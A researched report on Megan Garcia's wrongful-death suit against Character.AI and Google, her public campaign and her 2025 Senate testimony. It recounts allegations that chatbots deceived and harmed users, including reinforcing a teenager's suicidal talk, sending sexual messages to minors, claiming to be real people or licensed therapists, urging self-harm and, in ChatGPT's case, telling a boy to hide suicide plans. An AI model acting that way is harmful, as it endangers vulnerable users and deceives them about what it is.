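# Megan Garcia's campaign for child safety on AI chatbots, before and after the Character.AI settlement

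## Who is Megan Garcia, and why did she sue Character.AI?

Megan Garcia is a lawyer and mother of three from Orlando, Florida, who campaigns for legal safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots. Her oldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, at age 14, after ten months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people exchange messages with characters played by an AI program. Many of those characters work as companion chatbots, which are programs that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her written statement to a Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) says she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

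Most of the public account of Sewell's last year comes from his mother's court filings and that Senate statement. No court has made findings of fact about it.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell was a tall, quiet boy who as a child had wanted to build rockets. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) dates his first use of Character.AI to 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By early summer he was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom, and he quit the junior varsity basketball team. In the months that followed, his school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying for the app's $9.99 monthly subscription with the card he normally used for snacks. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices so he could keep using the app.

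Sewell's parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist suspected a kind of addiction and advised less social media, but didn't know that Sewell used Character.AI. Garcia relies heavily on this sequence of events to argue that the app caused his decline. The timing fits her account, but timing alone can't rule out that he became depressed for other reasons and turned to the app as a result.

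The chats are more direct evidence. Sewell talked mostly with chatbots named after characters in the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when they were apart. Some exchanges were sexual, although Garcia alleges that he had mentioned his age in his chats. She also alleges that after he wrote about suicide, the chatbot kept returning to the subject, and that one reply dismissed a doubt he had expressed about going through with it.

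Other passages are harder to classify. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), her order on whether the case could go ahead. In that passage, Sewell promises Dany that he will keep living, and the chatbot's reply asks him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. Users could also edit a character's replies, and some of the messages Garcia recovered are marked "edited". She could not tell whether the original wording had been better or worse, and argued that only the company could find out.

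On 23 February 2024, after Sewell got into trouble at school, his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later. In his last exchange with the Daenerys character, he wrote of coming home to her, and the replies urged him to do so. He died that evening. A dispute over his access records and final messages followed. The replies can be read as continuing a love story, which is close to Garcia's main complaint about the app's design. She told the Senate that the app had no mechanism to protect him or alert an adult. Such a mechanism is now called a crisis protocol, the steps a chatbot must take when a user speaks of suicide or self-harm.

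### How Character.AI works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character Technologies in November 2021 and opened Character.AI on the web in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The service runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns of human writing from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue the text it receives.

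To create a character, a user fills in a form with a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which usually includes sample dialogue. Users can also write a persona for themselves, as Sewell did when he became "Daenero". The model generates each reply to fit the character's description, the persona and the conversation so far. That reply then becomes part of the conversation and shapes the next one. So once a chat turns romantic, more romance becomes likely, even if the character's creator never intended it.

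The form influences the replies but does not determine them. In June 2024 a tester on Garcia's side created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges the character "kissed" the tester. Another character, made to avoid bad language, supplied a list of swear words on request. In a new chat it was less compliant at first but still supplied some. Such variation is expected from a system that works on probabilities.

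These tests had a legal purpose because Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. Garcia argued that a character's creator writes only the greeting and the company's model generates everything after it, so the words Sewell read were the company's own.

Someone might fall in love with such a program because people often treat conversational software as human. They have done this since the 1960s, when a very simple program called ELIZA convinced many of its users that they were talking to a psychotherapist. Google researchers warned in their paper on LaMDA, the language model that De Freitas's team built at the company, that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know that no human is involved. Garcia points out that Shazeer and De Freitas both co-wrote the paper.

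Character.AI's design added to the effect. The chat window looked like an ordinary messaging app, with the three dots that normally mean someone is typing. Replies contained hesitations such as "Uhm", and a voice feature let users hear their characters speak. Many characters said they were real people when asked, although the same screen had a disclaimer in small print that everything characters said was made up. Characters were always available, showed interest in whatever the user brought up, and could refer back to earlier parts of the conversation. Garcia argues that adolescents are especially vulnerable to these features because the parts of the brain that govern impulse control and weigh consequences are among the last to mature.

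### The complaint of October 2024

The original complaint has 93 pages and eleven counts, and names five defendants: Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its main claims are for product liability, the law that holds a maker responsible for harm from a defective product or missing warnings. Garcia alleged both a defective design and a failure to warn, each under two legal theories: strict liability, which does not require proof that the maker was careless, and negligence, which does.

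Another count is negligence per se, under which breaking a protective law can itself amount to negligence. Garcia cited a Florida statute against the online sexual exploitation of children. She also alleged deception under Florida's consumer protection act, because characters presented themselves as real people and licensed therapists. She claimed unjust enrichment over the subscription fees and personal data the company collected from a child, and intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct. The remaining counts concern Sewell's death: a wrongful death claim, a survivor action on behalf of his estate, and a claim for a parent's loss of her child's companionship.

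Garcia also listed design faults other than the human mannerisms. Until about July 2024, Apple's store rated the app for ages 12 and over, and nothing in the sign-up process kept children out. The app recommended sexualised characters to test accounts registered with the birth dates of 13-year-olds. In one test, in August 2024, the tester typed 80 words and the program generated 4,135, much of it sexual. A filter interrupted the testing eight times with a notice about inappropriate content, which Garcia took as proof that the company could block such replies when it chose to. Sewell had also interacted with a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist and had a displayed total of at least 27.4 million chats.

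These tests call for some caution because one side in a lawsuit ran them, for about two hours in total. They took place months after Sewell's death, and some of the testing came after the company had changed its settings. They show that the app could produce such replies to a child's account, but only the company's own records could have shown how often it did.

Garcia also had to address what a safer product would have looked like. Her alternatives included an adults-only service, a paid subscription as a barrier to children, parental controls, prominent warnings, an easy way to report harm, and characters without the human-like features. She asked for money and for court orders requiring filters against self-harm content, limits on the use of minors' data, warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors, and the deletion of models the company had trained on improperly obtained data.

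Garcia also sued Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had developed their chatbot work. Google had declined to release it, citing its policies on safety and fairness. Garcia alleges that the two men left to build the product free of those policies, and that Google continued to help them with money, staff, intellectual property and computing power. Character Technologies became a Google Cloud customer in May 2023. In August 2024, Google struck a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and hire back both founders. Garcia alleges that Google was in effect a co-creator of the app, and that the deal left Character Technologies a shell.

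Two organisations signed the complaint as her lawyers. One was the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm whose team was led by Matthew Bergman. The other was Meetali Jain's Tech Justice Law Project, based in Washington, D.C. Jain summarised the theory of the case in a press release from the project: "the deception is by design, and the platform itself is the predator." A third group, the Center for Humane Technology, publicly supported the case. Jain and the center's Camille Carlton responded jointly to the May 2025 ruling in the center's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

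### The defence

"We care deeply about the safety of our users," Character.AI said in a statement quoted in Value The Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In court, its lawyers asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. Their first main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because the characters' replies are speech that users have a right to receive. They compared the characters to figures in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, and warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry if the court ruled otherwise. Their second main argument was that product liability does not apply to Character.AI because it is a service.

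The defendants also raised narrower objections. The company denied that it owed Sewell a legal duty, arguing that it had no special relationship with him. Google said it was only an investor and a supplier of computing services, and had neither made nor distributed the app. The founders, who live in California, said a Florida court had no power over them personally.

### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Conway's order, filed on 21 May 2025, let most of the case proceed. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling "first-of-its-kind".

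Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. A federal court in Connecticut had rejected a mother's product claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured person blamed its design for distracting a driver, and Conway followed the same reasoning. She treated Garcia's complaints about the lack of age checks, the missing reporting tools, the human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content as claims about design. The mannerisms are an awkward fit, since an "Uhm" is itself a word, and Conway did not explain how far that category extends.

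Conway first held that Character Technologies may invoke its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor argue on behalf of customers whom a law barred from buying. This did not establish that users have a right to receive the chatbot's replies, and she called that right "purported". The company still had to show that the replies are speech. She found its argument weak because its lawyers had listed protected media without explaining how a language model's output resembles them. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested that an algorithm carrying out a person's decision to exclude a message may differ from an AI tool that makes the decision itself, because in the second case perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

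The judge declined to decide the point in the company's favour, which left the company free to raise it again with better arguments and a fuller record. The only point she settled, in a footnote, was that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

Google stayed in the case on two theories, as the alleged maker of a component and as an alleged accomplice with actual knowledge of the danger. Conway noted that Garcia had alleged more than the use of similar technology that Google had already made public, which alone would not have been enough. The only claim Conway dismissed outright was intentional infliction of emotional distress, because such claims typically require offensive physical contact and because the conduct had been directed at Sewell when his mother was not present. Conway also dismissed Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request.

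In an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had power over the founders, and allowed them to renew their objection afterwards. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* goes further than the order, crediting the ruling with having "pierced the corporate veil", that is, with making the founders answerable for the company. Shazeer renewed his objection in August 2025. In a declaration under penalty of perjury, which Garcia attached to her Senate statement, he denied having founded the company to escape Google's safety rules and said that its model contained no proprietary Google code or data. By then Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., had joined the suit as a second plaintiff.

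Garcia's lawyers welcomed the decision as "truly historic" in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). But the free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and pointed out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal at this stage. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, said that early wins of this kind might turn out to be "false hope" for plaintiffs.

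Conway's order gave Garcia the right to demand documents and testimony from Character.AI and Google, and a written opinion that other families' lawyers could cite. But the sceptics have a point that an order like this settles little. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, she did not rule on Section 230, and her reasoning does not bind other judges.

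## How did she take her warning to the public?

Garcia began giving interviews as soon as she filed her suit. In October 2024 she spoke to CNN and to Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who played part of their conversation on his podcast, *Hard Fork*. Greenfield (2024) drew on both interviews for a Fortune article, *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*. On CNN, Garcia described Character.AI as a product "designed to keep our kids addicted and to manipulate them". In January 2025 Taylor Owen interviewed her and her lawyer Meetali Jain for the podcast episode *Machines Like Us S1E18 — Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025).

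In a later essay, Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother's Call to Action* (2025), she explained why she had gone public. Looking for answers after Sewell's death, she spent months reading online forums where users, many of them children, wrote that they were addicted to their characters or believed they were talking to real people. She also read research on how such apps hold people's attention. She concluded that no U.S. law protected children from this, and she feared another family would go through the same thing. "I could just see the writing on the wall," she said in the BBC's *'A predator in your home'* (November 2025).

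Alaap Shah, a Washington lawyer, agreed with Garcia in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* that no regulations dealt with emotional harm from AI tools, but he added that federal and state authorities could already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Garcia's own suit relied partly on Florida's consumer protection act. Still, no rule in 2024 required chatbot companies to protect children before anyone came to harm.

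### Blaming the design

In public, as in court, Garcia blamed the product more than any single conversation. She told CNN that the designers had released the app without proper guardrails, safety measures or testing. Her criticism gave parents who had never heard of Character.AI a reason to worry, because a design fault could affect any child who used the app. It also suggested a remedy, since the company could change the design. Character.AI told the BBC it denied her allegations.

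Anyone who opened the app could see that, as Garcia said, the characters wrote like people and were always available. Her claim that the company meant to addict and manipulate children is harder to check, because it depends on what the staff knew and wanted, which screenshots of the app can't show.

Garcia also made a more emotional comparison, telling the BBC that a companion chatbot is "like having a predator or a stranger in your home", and more dangerous because children often hide it. The comparison is easy to grasp because parents already know how to think about strangers who approach their children, but it's less accurate about the technology. A predator intends harm, whereas Garcia's product liability claims didn't require anyone to have intended it. Another mother who sued Character.AI had the same difficulty in her written statement to the Senate, where she blamed "the chatbot—or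 rather, the people programming it". The programmers hadn't written the replies, and Garcia's argument about design is strongest when it focuses on the system they built.

### Should the parents have noticed?

Garcia can expect people to ask why she didn't step in, and she answers that she was watching for a different danger. In the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Meets Catholic Mother Who Lost Son to AI Chatbot*, she said that Sewell's parents controlled the passcodes, checked his phone regularly, and talked to him about predators and explicit material. When she asked whom he was texting, he told her it was "just an AI bot" and not a person. "I felt relieved," she told Roose. She had pictured something like an avatar in one of his games.

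Other parents say they also missed what was happening online. A British mother told the BBC that she had checked her 13-year-old son's computer several times and found nothing wrong. His older brother later discovered that the boy had installed a VPN, software that disguises an internet connection, to use Character.AI. The family then found months of chatbot messages that declared love for the boy, criticised his parents and became sexual. The Texas mother who wrote of "the people programming it" says she had set parental controls and screen-time limits and allowed her son no social media.

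No outsider can check how strictly any of these families applied their rules, but their central point, that parents in 2023 didn't know what a companion chatbot was, is believable. Robbie Torney, who worked on AI at Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, told Greenfield in October 2024, "This is on nobody's radar". The defence gets weaker with time, partly because of Garcia's own work, since a parent who has heard her story has less reason to feel relieved by the words "just an AI". It also doesn't settle how much responsibility the company should bear, which depends largely on what the company knew about the risks and how clearly it told parents.

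Garcia explains the warning signs mainly by describing Sewell. She told ABA Journal that he withdrew from sport and family and that his grades fell. Greenfield printed her story alongside a checklist that Common Sense Media had written with mental health specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. The checklist includes those signs, as well as changes in sleep and loss of interest in old hobbies. Sewell showed most of these, but so do many teenagers with depression who have never used a chatbot. Other items are more specific: distress when the child can't reach the companion, romantic feelings for it, and a habit of discussing problems only with it.

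Common Sense Media advised parents to seek professional help if a child withdrew from people in favour of the AI, became very defensive about using it, or spoke of self-harm. Sewell's own therapist never learned about the app, which suggests that doctors and therapists could discover something the general symptoms don't reveal by asking young patients directly about chatbots. Torney said that parents can use a child's mention of talking to an AI as an opening to find out more, and that they shouldn't assume it is safer because no person is involved.

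### The chatbots that imitated Sewell

On 19 March 2025, while the judge was still considering the companies' request to dismiss the case, Garcia found a chatbot on Character.AI that imitated her dead son, Sewell. Her lawyers searched the app and found several more. Nolan (2025) reported the discovery the next day in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*. The chatbots used Sewell's name and photograph, and their profiles and automated messages included "help me" and "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". According to the lawyers, one also offered voice calls that imitated his voice.

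Jain tried one of the characters and recalled in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026) that the voice was "eerily similar". When she asked it about Sewell's family, who missed him terribly, it replied that it missed them too but could help more people "in this consciousness". The Bureau places Garcia's phone call about the characters soon after Jain took the case in 2024. Nolan's date is more reliable because she reported the discovery as it happened.

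The lawyers said they were "horrified" and accused technology companies of exploiting people's pictures and digital identities. Character.AI replied that the characters broke its terms of service and that it had removed them. It said users create hundreds of thousands of characters every day, its staff look for violations as well as responding to reports, and it kept adding to a list of blocked characters. When Nolan's article appeared, three of the characters were gone. A fourth, "Sewell", was still visible but gave an error message when someone opened a chat.

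Users probably made these characters, as they make most characters on the app, and some of the profiles read like jokes at Sewell's expense. That doesn't entirely excuse the company. In October 2024 the BBC had reported on Character.AI chatbots that imitated two dead British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide-related material online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered in 2023. By March 2025 the company also knew Sewell's name, because his mother was suing it. Blocking that name would have stopped the most obvious imitations, although users could have got around the block with a different spelling. Garcia's lawyers went further and said the company had "turned a blind eye". The public facts don't show that anyone at Character.AI knew about these particular characters before Garcia found them, but the company's checks had missed them.

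### Rome, the foundation and the BBC

By then, Garcia had found a second audience in the Catholic Church. While researching companion chatbots, she wrote to Michael Baggot, an American priest and bioethics scholar in Rome who studies people's intimate relationships with AI. He answered her questions about the technology and became her spiritual guide, and she began attending Mass regularly again after years as a lapsed Catholic. On the first anniversary of Sewell's death, she attended a Mass for him at St Peter's Basilica.

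Her essay in Crisis Magazine, published in June 2025, takes one of its main ideas from Baggot. He argues that social media built an "attention economy", in which companies profit from the time people spend on screens, and that chatbots are now creating an "intimacy economy", in which companies profit from people's private thoughts and feelings. Garcia asked Catholics to make sure the Church acted on its statements about AI. She also repeated her argument about design and added a moral one, that a machine that imitates love draws lonely people away from each other. The moral argument is broader than her lawsuit because it would apply even to a chatbot that never mentioned sex or suicide.

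She also founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which, according to ABA Journal, raises awareness of the dangers of AI chatbots. Catholic Connect's *Mother turns grief into national AI safety campaign for Catholic families* calls it the Blessed Mother Mary Foundation and describes her as its chair.

In its issue of 8 September 2025, *Time* magazine included Garcia in its list of influential people in AI, describing her as a "chatbot-harms activist". The list also included Pope Leo XIV and the heads of several research groups. She testified before a US Senate subcommittee later that month. She also spoke to state lawmakers in Georgia that year, Courthouse News reported.

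She returned to Rome in November and spoke on the 7th at the Builders AI Forum, a conference for Catholics who work with AI. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025) describes how Jose Pacheco of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearly cried as he retold her story to the other participants. The audience mattered because many of its members were building AI products; the event's sponsor makes a Catholic chatbot.

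Six days later Pope Leo received the participants of a second meeting (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the Conference "The Dignity of Children and Adolescents"*, 2025). *Pope Leo XIV calls for stronger protection of minors*, a report by the Italian news agency 9colonne, lists Garcia among those present. She told the Register she had held up a small picture of Sewell and asked the Pope to pray for him. In his speech Leo called for better data protection laws and ethical standards for AI. He also said rules would not be enough without daily effort from parents and teachers, which puts more of the work on families than Garcia usually does.

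Between the two Rome events, the BBC broadcast her first British interview, with Laura Kuenssberg. Character.AI had just announced that it would stop people under 18 from chatting with its characters. Garcia welcomed the decision but called it bittersweet, because it came too late for Sewell. She told the Register that it would save "millions of children", a figure nobody can confirm. The app had more than 20 million users, many of them adults. She was more careful about enforcement, saying that much depended on the company's age assurance, the methods it uses to check or estimate a user's age.

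### The parents' network

Garcia took her warning to an existing movement of parents. Around 2024 she joined a video call with parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths, and told them about Sewell. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes everyone on the call in tears. One of them was Julianna Arnold, whose 17-year-old daughter Coco died in 2022 after a man she had met on Instagram gave her fentanyl. "We knew then that AI was our issue, too," Arnold said.

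These parents had years of experience in Washington. They had campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would have made social media companies design their platforms to be less addictive and harmful. In 2024 more than a dozen of them held up photographs of their children at a Senate hearing, where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stood and apologised to them. The Senate passed the bill by a large majority, but it failed in the House of Representatives. Early in 2025 Arnold and nine other families founded Parents Rise, which also lobbies state governments. Later that year, families harmed by chatbots sought out groups like hers.

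Arnold says of the two causes, "Same problems, just called a different technology." That is largely true of the compulsive use that both sets of parents describe, but less true of the law, since Garcia's lawyers had argued that Section 230, which protects social media companies, doesn't cover a chatbot's replies.

Most of Garcia's closest allies came to the cause through their own lawsuits. After she sued, other families began calling Jain's organisation, among them Matthew and Maria Raine of California, according to Time's *Meetali Jain* (2026). Their son Adam died by suicide at 16. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* summarises their allegation that the chatbot acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI has expressed sympathy and denies that it is liable. The Raines widened the campaign because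 ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, used for homework and office work. A law that covered only apps with romantic or fictional characters might not have helped Adam.

Cynthia Montoya, of Thornton, Colorado, lost her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell died. She and Juliana's father, Wil Peralta, sued Character.AI in September 2025. They had closely monitored their daughter's life online and thought she was texting friends. "I didn't know it existed," Montoya said of the app in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), which accompanied a *60 Minutes* broadcast that December. The programme's journalists read more than 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with a character called Hero and counted 55 times she told it she felt suicidal. Their count makes this one of the better-documented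 cases, since the evidence doesn't come only from the family's court papers. The report included a clip of Garcia's Senate testimony.

The Texas mother sued in December 2024, two months after Garcia, and testified at the same Senate hearing. Her placard read "Ms. Jane Doe" (Fortune, 2025), and she signed her written statement only with her initials, A.F. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), she describes herself as a mother of four who runs a dental office in East Texas. Her autistic son began using Character.AI in 2023. She alleges that its chatbots encouraged him to hurt himself, turned him against his parents and their church, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He survived, and was living in a treatment centre when she testified. She wrote that "Megan Garcia gave me the courage" to sue. After the hearing, Character.AI sent its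 sympathies to the parents who had spoken, in a statement to NPR (*Their teenage sons died by suicide*).

Many of these families share lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought both Garcia's suit and A.F.'s, and the Law Center also represents Juliana's parents. This helps to explain why the families so often describe design, addiction and grooming in similar terms. The shared language made the campaign easier to follow, but it also means that their descriptions aren't fully independent. By July 2026 Jain estimated that about 250 people had contacted her organisation about harm they blamed on chatbots. Roughly 80 per cent were men, so the reported harm extends well beyond the children at the centre of Garcia's campaign.

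In December 2025 the parents' groups went back to Washington to oppose preemption, some lawmakers' plan to override or bar state AI laws. One evening they projected the words "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art. Among the protesters was Lori Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee died by suicide in 2020 after seeing what Schott calls toxic content on social media. Arnold and other parents met staff of John Thune, the Senate majority leader, but the staff wouldn't tell them whether Thune supported their cause. Other lawmakers declined to meet them.

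## What did she tell the US Senate?

On 16 September 2025, Garcia testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The hearing was the first major one by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. It lasted less than two hours, and three Republican and four Democratic senators took part, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it alongside Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat.

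Three of the five witnesses were parents. The Texas mother who had sued Character.AI two months after Garcia did testified first, as Jane Doe, and told her story in public for the first time. Garcia followed, and then Matthew Raine, whose son Adam had used ChatGPT. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who represented the American Psychological Association. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Juliana Peralta's parents sued Character.AI on the day of the hearing. Torney and Senator Amy Klobuchar both brought up her death.

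No company testified. Hawley said he had invited several and had asked Mark Zuckerberg directly to come or send someone from Meta. Neither he nor Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) named the others, so it is unclear whether Character.AI was invited. Hawley took the companies' absence as proof that they wanted no accountability. It also meant that nobody in the room disputed the parents' testimony, which Hawley had called "the truth" before the first witness spoke.

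### Her statement

Garcia used her five minutes to read a shortened version of her written statement. She spoke first about Sewell, saying that his death was the result of "prolonged abuse" by chatbots, and then about the people who had built them.

Garcia first said that Character.AI's makers had designed the chatbots to have human mannerisms, to mirror and validate a child's emotions, and to keep a memory that builds up a psychological profile of the user. In her written testimony, she added that the chatbots were always available and acted possessively, which distanced children from the people around them. She also cited public reports that users averaged more than two hours a day on the app.

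Garcia relied mainly on interviews with Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, to show what the makers intended. In a February 2023 podcast, he said the app was meant to replace "your mom", not Google. Garcia wrote that he had "bragged" about this, but at the hearing she said he had "joked". The spoken version is fairer to him. A joke is poor evidence of a plan to come between children and their parents, though it suggests that Shazeer saw the app more as a source of companionship than of information.

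The senators readily accepted that a chatbot is a product with a faulty design. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared it to a car with bad brakes and rejected Character.AI's argument in court that a chatbot is a service. Prinstein said the problem was the programming that keeps children engaged and makes them think they are talking to a human: "It's not the content." Judge Conway had made much the same distinction between design and content four months earlier, when she let the product claims go ahead.

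Garcia's second claim was that the sexually explicit messages Sewell received were "sexual abuse, plain and simple", and she had attached examples. She said that an adult who had sent them to a child would be in prison, whereas the company defended them as free speech. She told the senators that the court had rejected that defence "so far". The qualification was important because Conway had only declined to accept the defence at that stage.

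When Klobuchar asked why companies would send children such messages, Garcia said she believed the reason was engagement. She said teenagers are curious about sex, and the subject, often raised by the chatbot, can keep them in conversations for four hours. That is a plausible commercial motive, but she offered no company document to support it. Hawley tried to support her explanation with leaked Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. He acknowledged that Meta was a different company, but said "it's the same policy", and Garcia agreed. Nobody produced a similar document from Character.AI. The filter notices that appeared during Garcia's tests of the app suggest that the company at least tried to block some sexual content.

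She also said that chatbots had posed as psychotherapists and falsely claimed to have a licence. According to the court papers she attached, Sewell talked to separate characters as romantic partner and therapist, and one of them presented itself as a licensed therapist. Her written statement makes them sound like a single companion chatbot. Prinstein explained that existing law may not stop this, because most states control who may use the title "psychologist", but not "therapist" or "psychotherapy". He said that a Character.AI chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychologist too, and that his association had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

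Garcia's last claim was that the founders had raced to market. She quoted Shazeer as saying on an April 2023 podcast that they wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". In another interview he had said that the technology wasn't perfect but that they wanted to "let people use it however they want". Garcia concluded that "the goal was never safety". The quotations show that the founders put speed first, but the court papers attached to her statement are more useful than the podcasts for judging whether the founders also knew of the danger.

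Those papers include a declaration by Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. In a paper that year, she and seven co-authors warned that applications built to believably mimic humans carried a "risk of extreme harms". Shazeer was still at Google during the public argument over the paper and her departure, and he later co-wrote the company's own paper on LaMDA, which discussed safety. He therefore had good reason to know about the general risk, but this does not establish Garcia's claim that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". Shazeer denied in his declaration that he set out to build anything dangerous.

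She ended by comparing chatbots to tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys, all of which Congress had eventually dealt with. The spoken statement contained no list of demands. The written one had six: 

- to protect state laws on product liability and consumer protection; 
- to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot messages to children; 
- to require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols; 
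- to give parents access to their children's data; 
- to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children; 
- to keep investigating the industry. 

Congress can't fully deliver the fifth, because the courts decide what the First Amendment protects.

### Sewell's last messages

Garcia's complaint about messages she had never seen drew the most sympathy. Through the lawsuit, she had learned that Sewell wrote more messages in the minutes before he died than those already public. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not, because Character.AI had claimed them as confidential "trade secrets". She told the senators that no company should be able to tell a parent that it owns a child's last thoughts.

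A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business because its competitors don't have it. In a lawsuit, a company often has to give such information to the other side's lawyers, but it can ask for limits on who else may read it, usually to protect things like source code. A large collection of chats might also qualify as a trade secret, since it shows how people use a product and can be used to train a new model. A 14-year-old's last few words seem much less likely to help a competitor.

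Eight days before the hearing, Garcia's lawyers had cited one of the messages in a brief arguing that the Florida court should keep Shazeer in the lawsuit. Sewell had sent it to his chatbot character minutes before his death, and the lawyers called it their "most significant evidence to date" that the app had caused his death. They had also questioned Shazeer about it under oath. The public copy of the brief, which Garcia attached to her Senate statement, omits the message. Neither she nor anyone outside the case could judge whether the evidence was as strong as her lawyers believed.

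Belanger (2025) reported in *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration for $100* that Character.AI denied refusing Garcia her son's chat logs. Garcia's account and the company's may be closer than they sound, because the company could have given the messages to her lawyers on terms that stopped them from showing her.

In answer to a question from Klobuchar, Garcia said parents should have a right to know if their child uses a chatbot and if the conversations show that the child is in danger. That right would apply while the child is alive, so it goes further than access to the records of a child who has died.

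### What each witness asked for

Near the end of her questioning time, Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked every witness for the one thing they most wanted from the companies or from Congress. Garcia named three. First, she wanted rules requiring companies to test products properly and make them suitable for children before release. Second, she wanted Congress to force the companies to publish their research, because "they know what these companies are doing, we don't," and she said that knowledge was needed to protect children. Third, she wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, which she considered unsafe for children in their current form.

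Doe also asked for safeguards before release and for age ratings that parents could trust. She said she would have been more cautious if she had known Character.AI's "12 plus" rating in Apple's store was wrong. Like Garcia, she believed a warning would have changed what she did.

Raine answered differently, calling parental controls "the very, very minimum" and saying he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam. He wanted the makers to build in "some sense of morality", starting with the principle that suicide and self-harm are bad. He argued that OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT already refused to discuss some politically sensitive topics. In his opening statement, he had said that when Adam wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT told him to keep them hidden. He had also asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe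 or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. A safer model would protect users of any age, including the adults Raine was worried about, whom age verification would not help.

Torney made his request in one sentence: "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." His rule was narrower than Garcia's, which, taken literally, would also keep a 17-year-old from using ChatGPT for homework. Garcia wasn't consistent on this, because one of her six written demands was a ban on romantic messages to children, which would make little sense if children couldn't use chatbots at all. Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human, a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists, protection for children's data, and clear rules on who is liable for harm.

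Some senators had proposed a law to stop states from regulating AI, and Klobuchar then asked whether any witness thought this was a good idea. "I don't," Garcia said. Raine said the technology was too dangerous and had moved too fast, and nobody defended the proposal. Garcia had a direct interest in the issue, since her lawsuit rested on Florida law and Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

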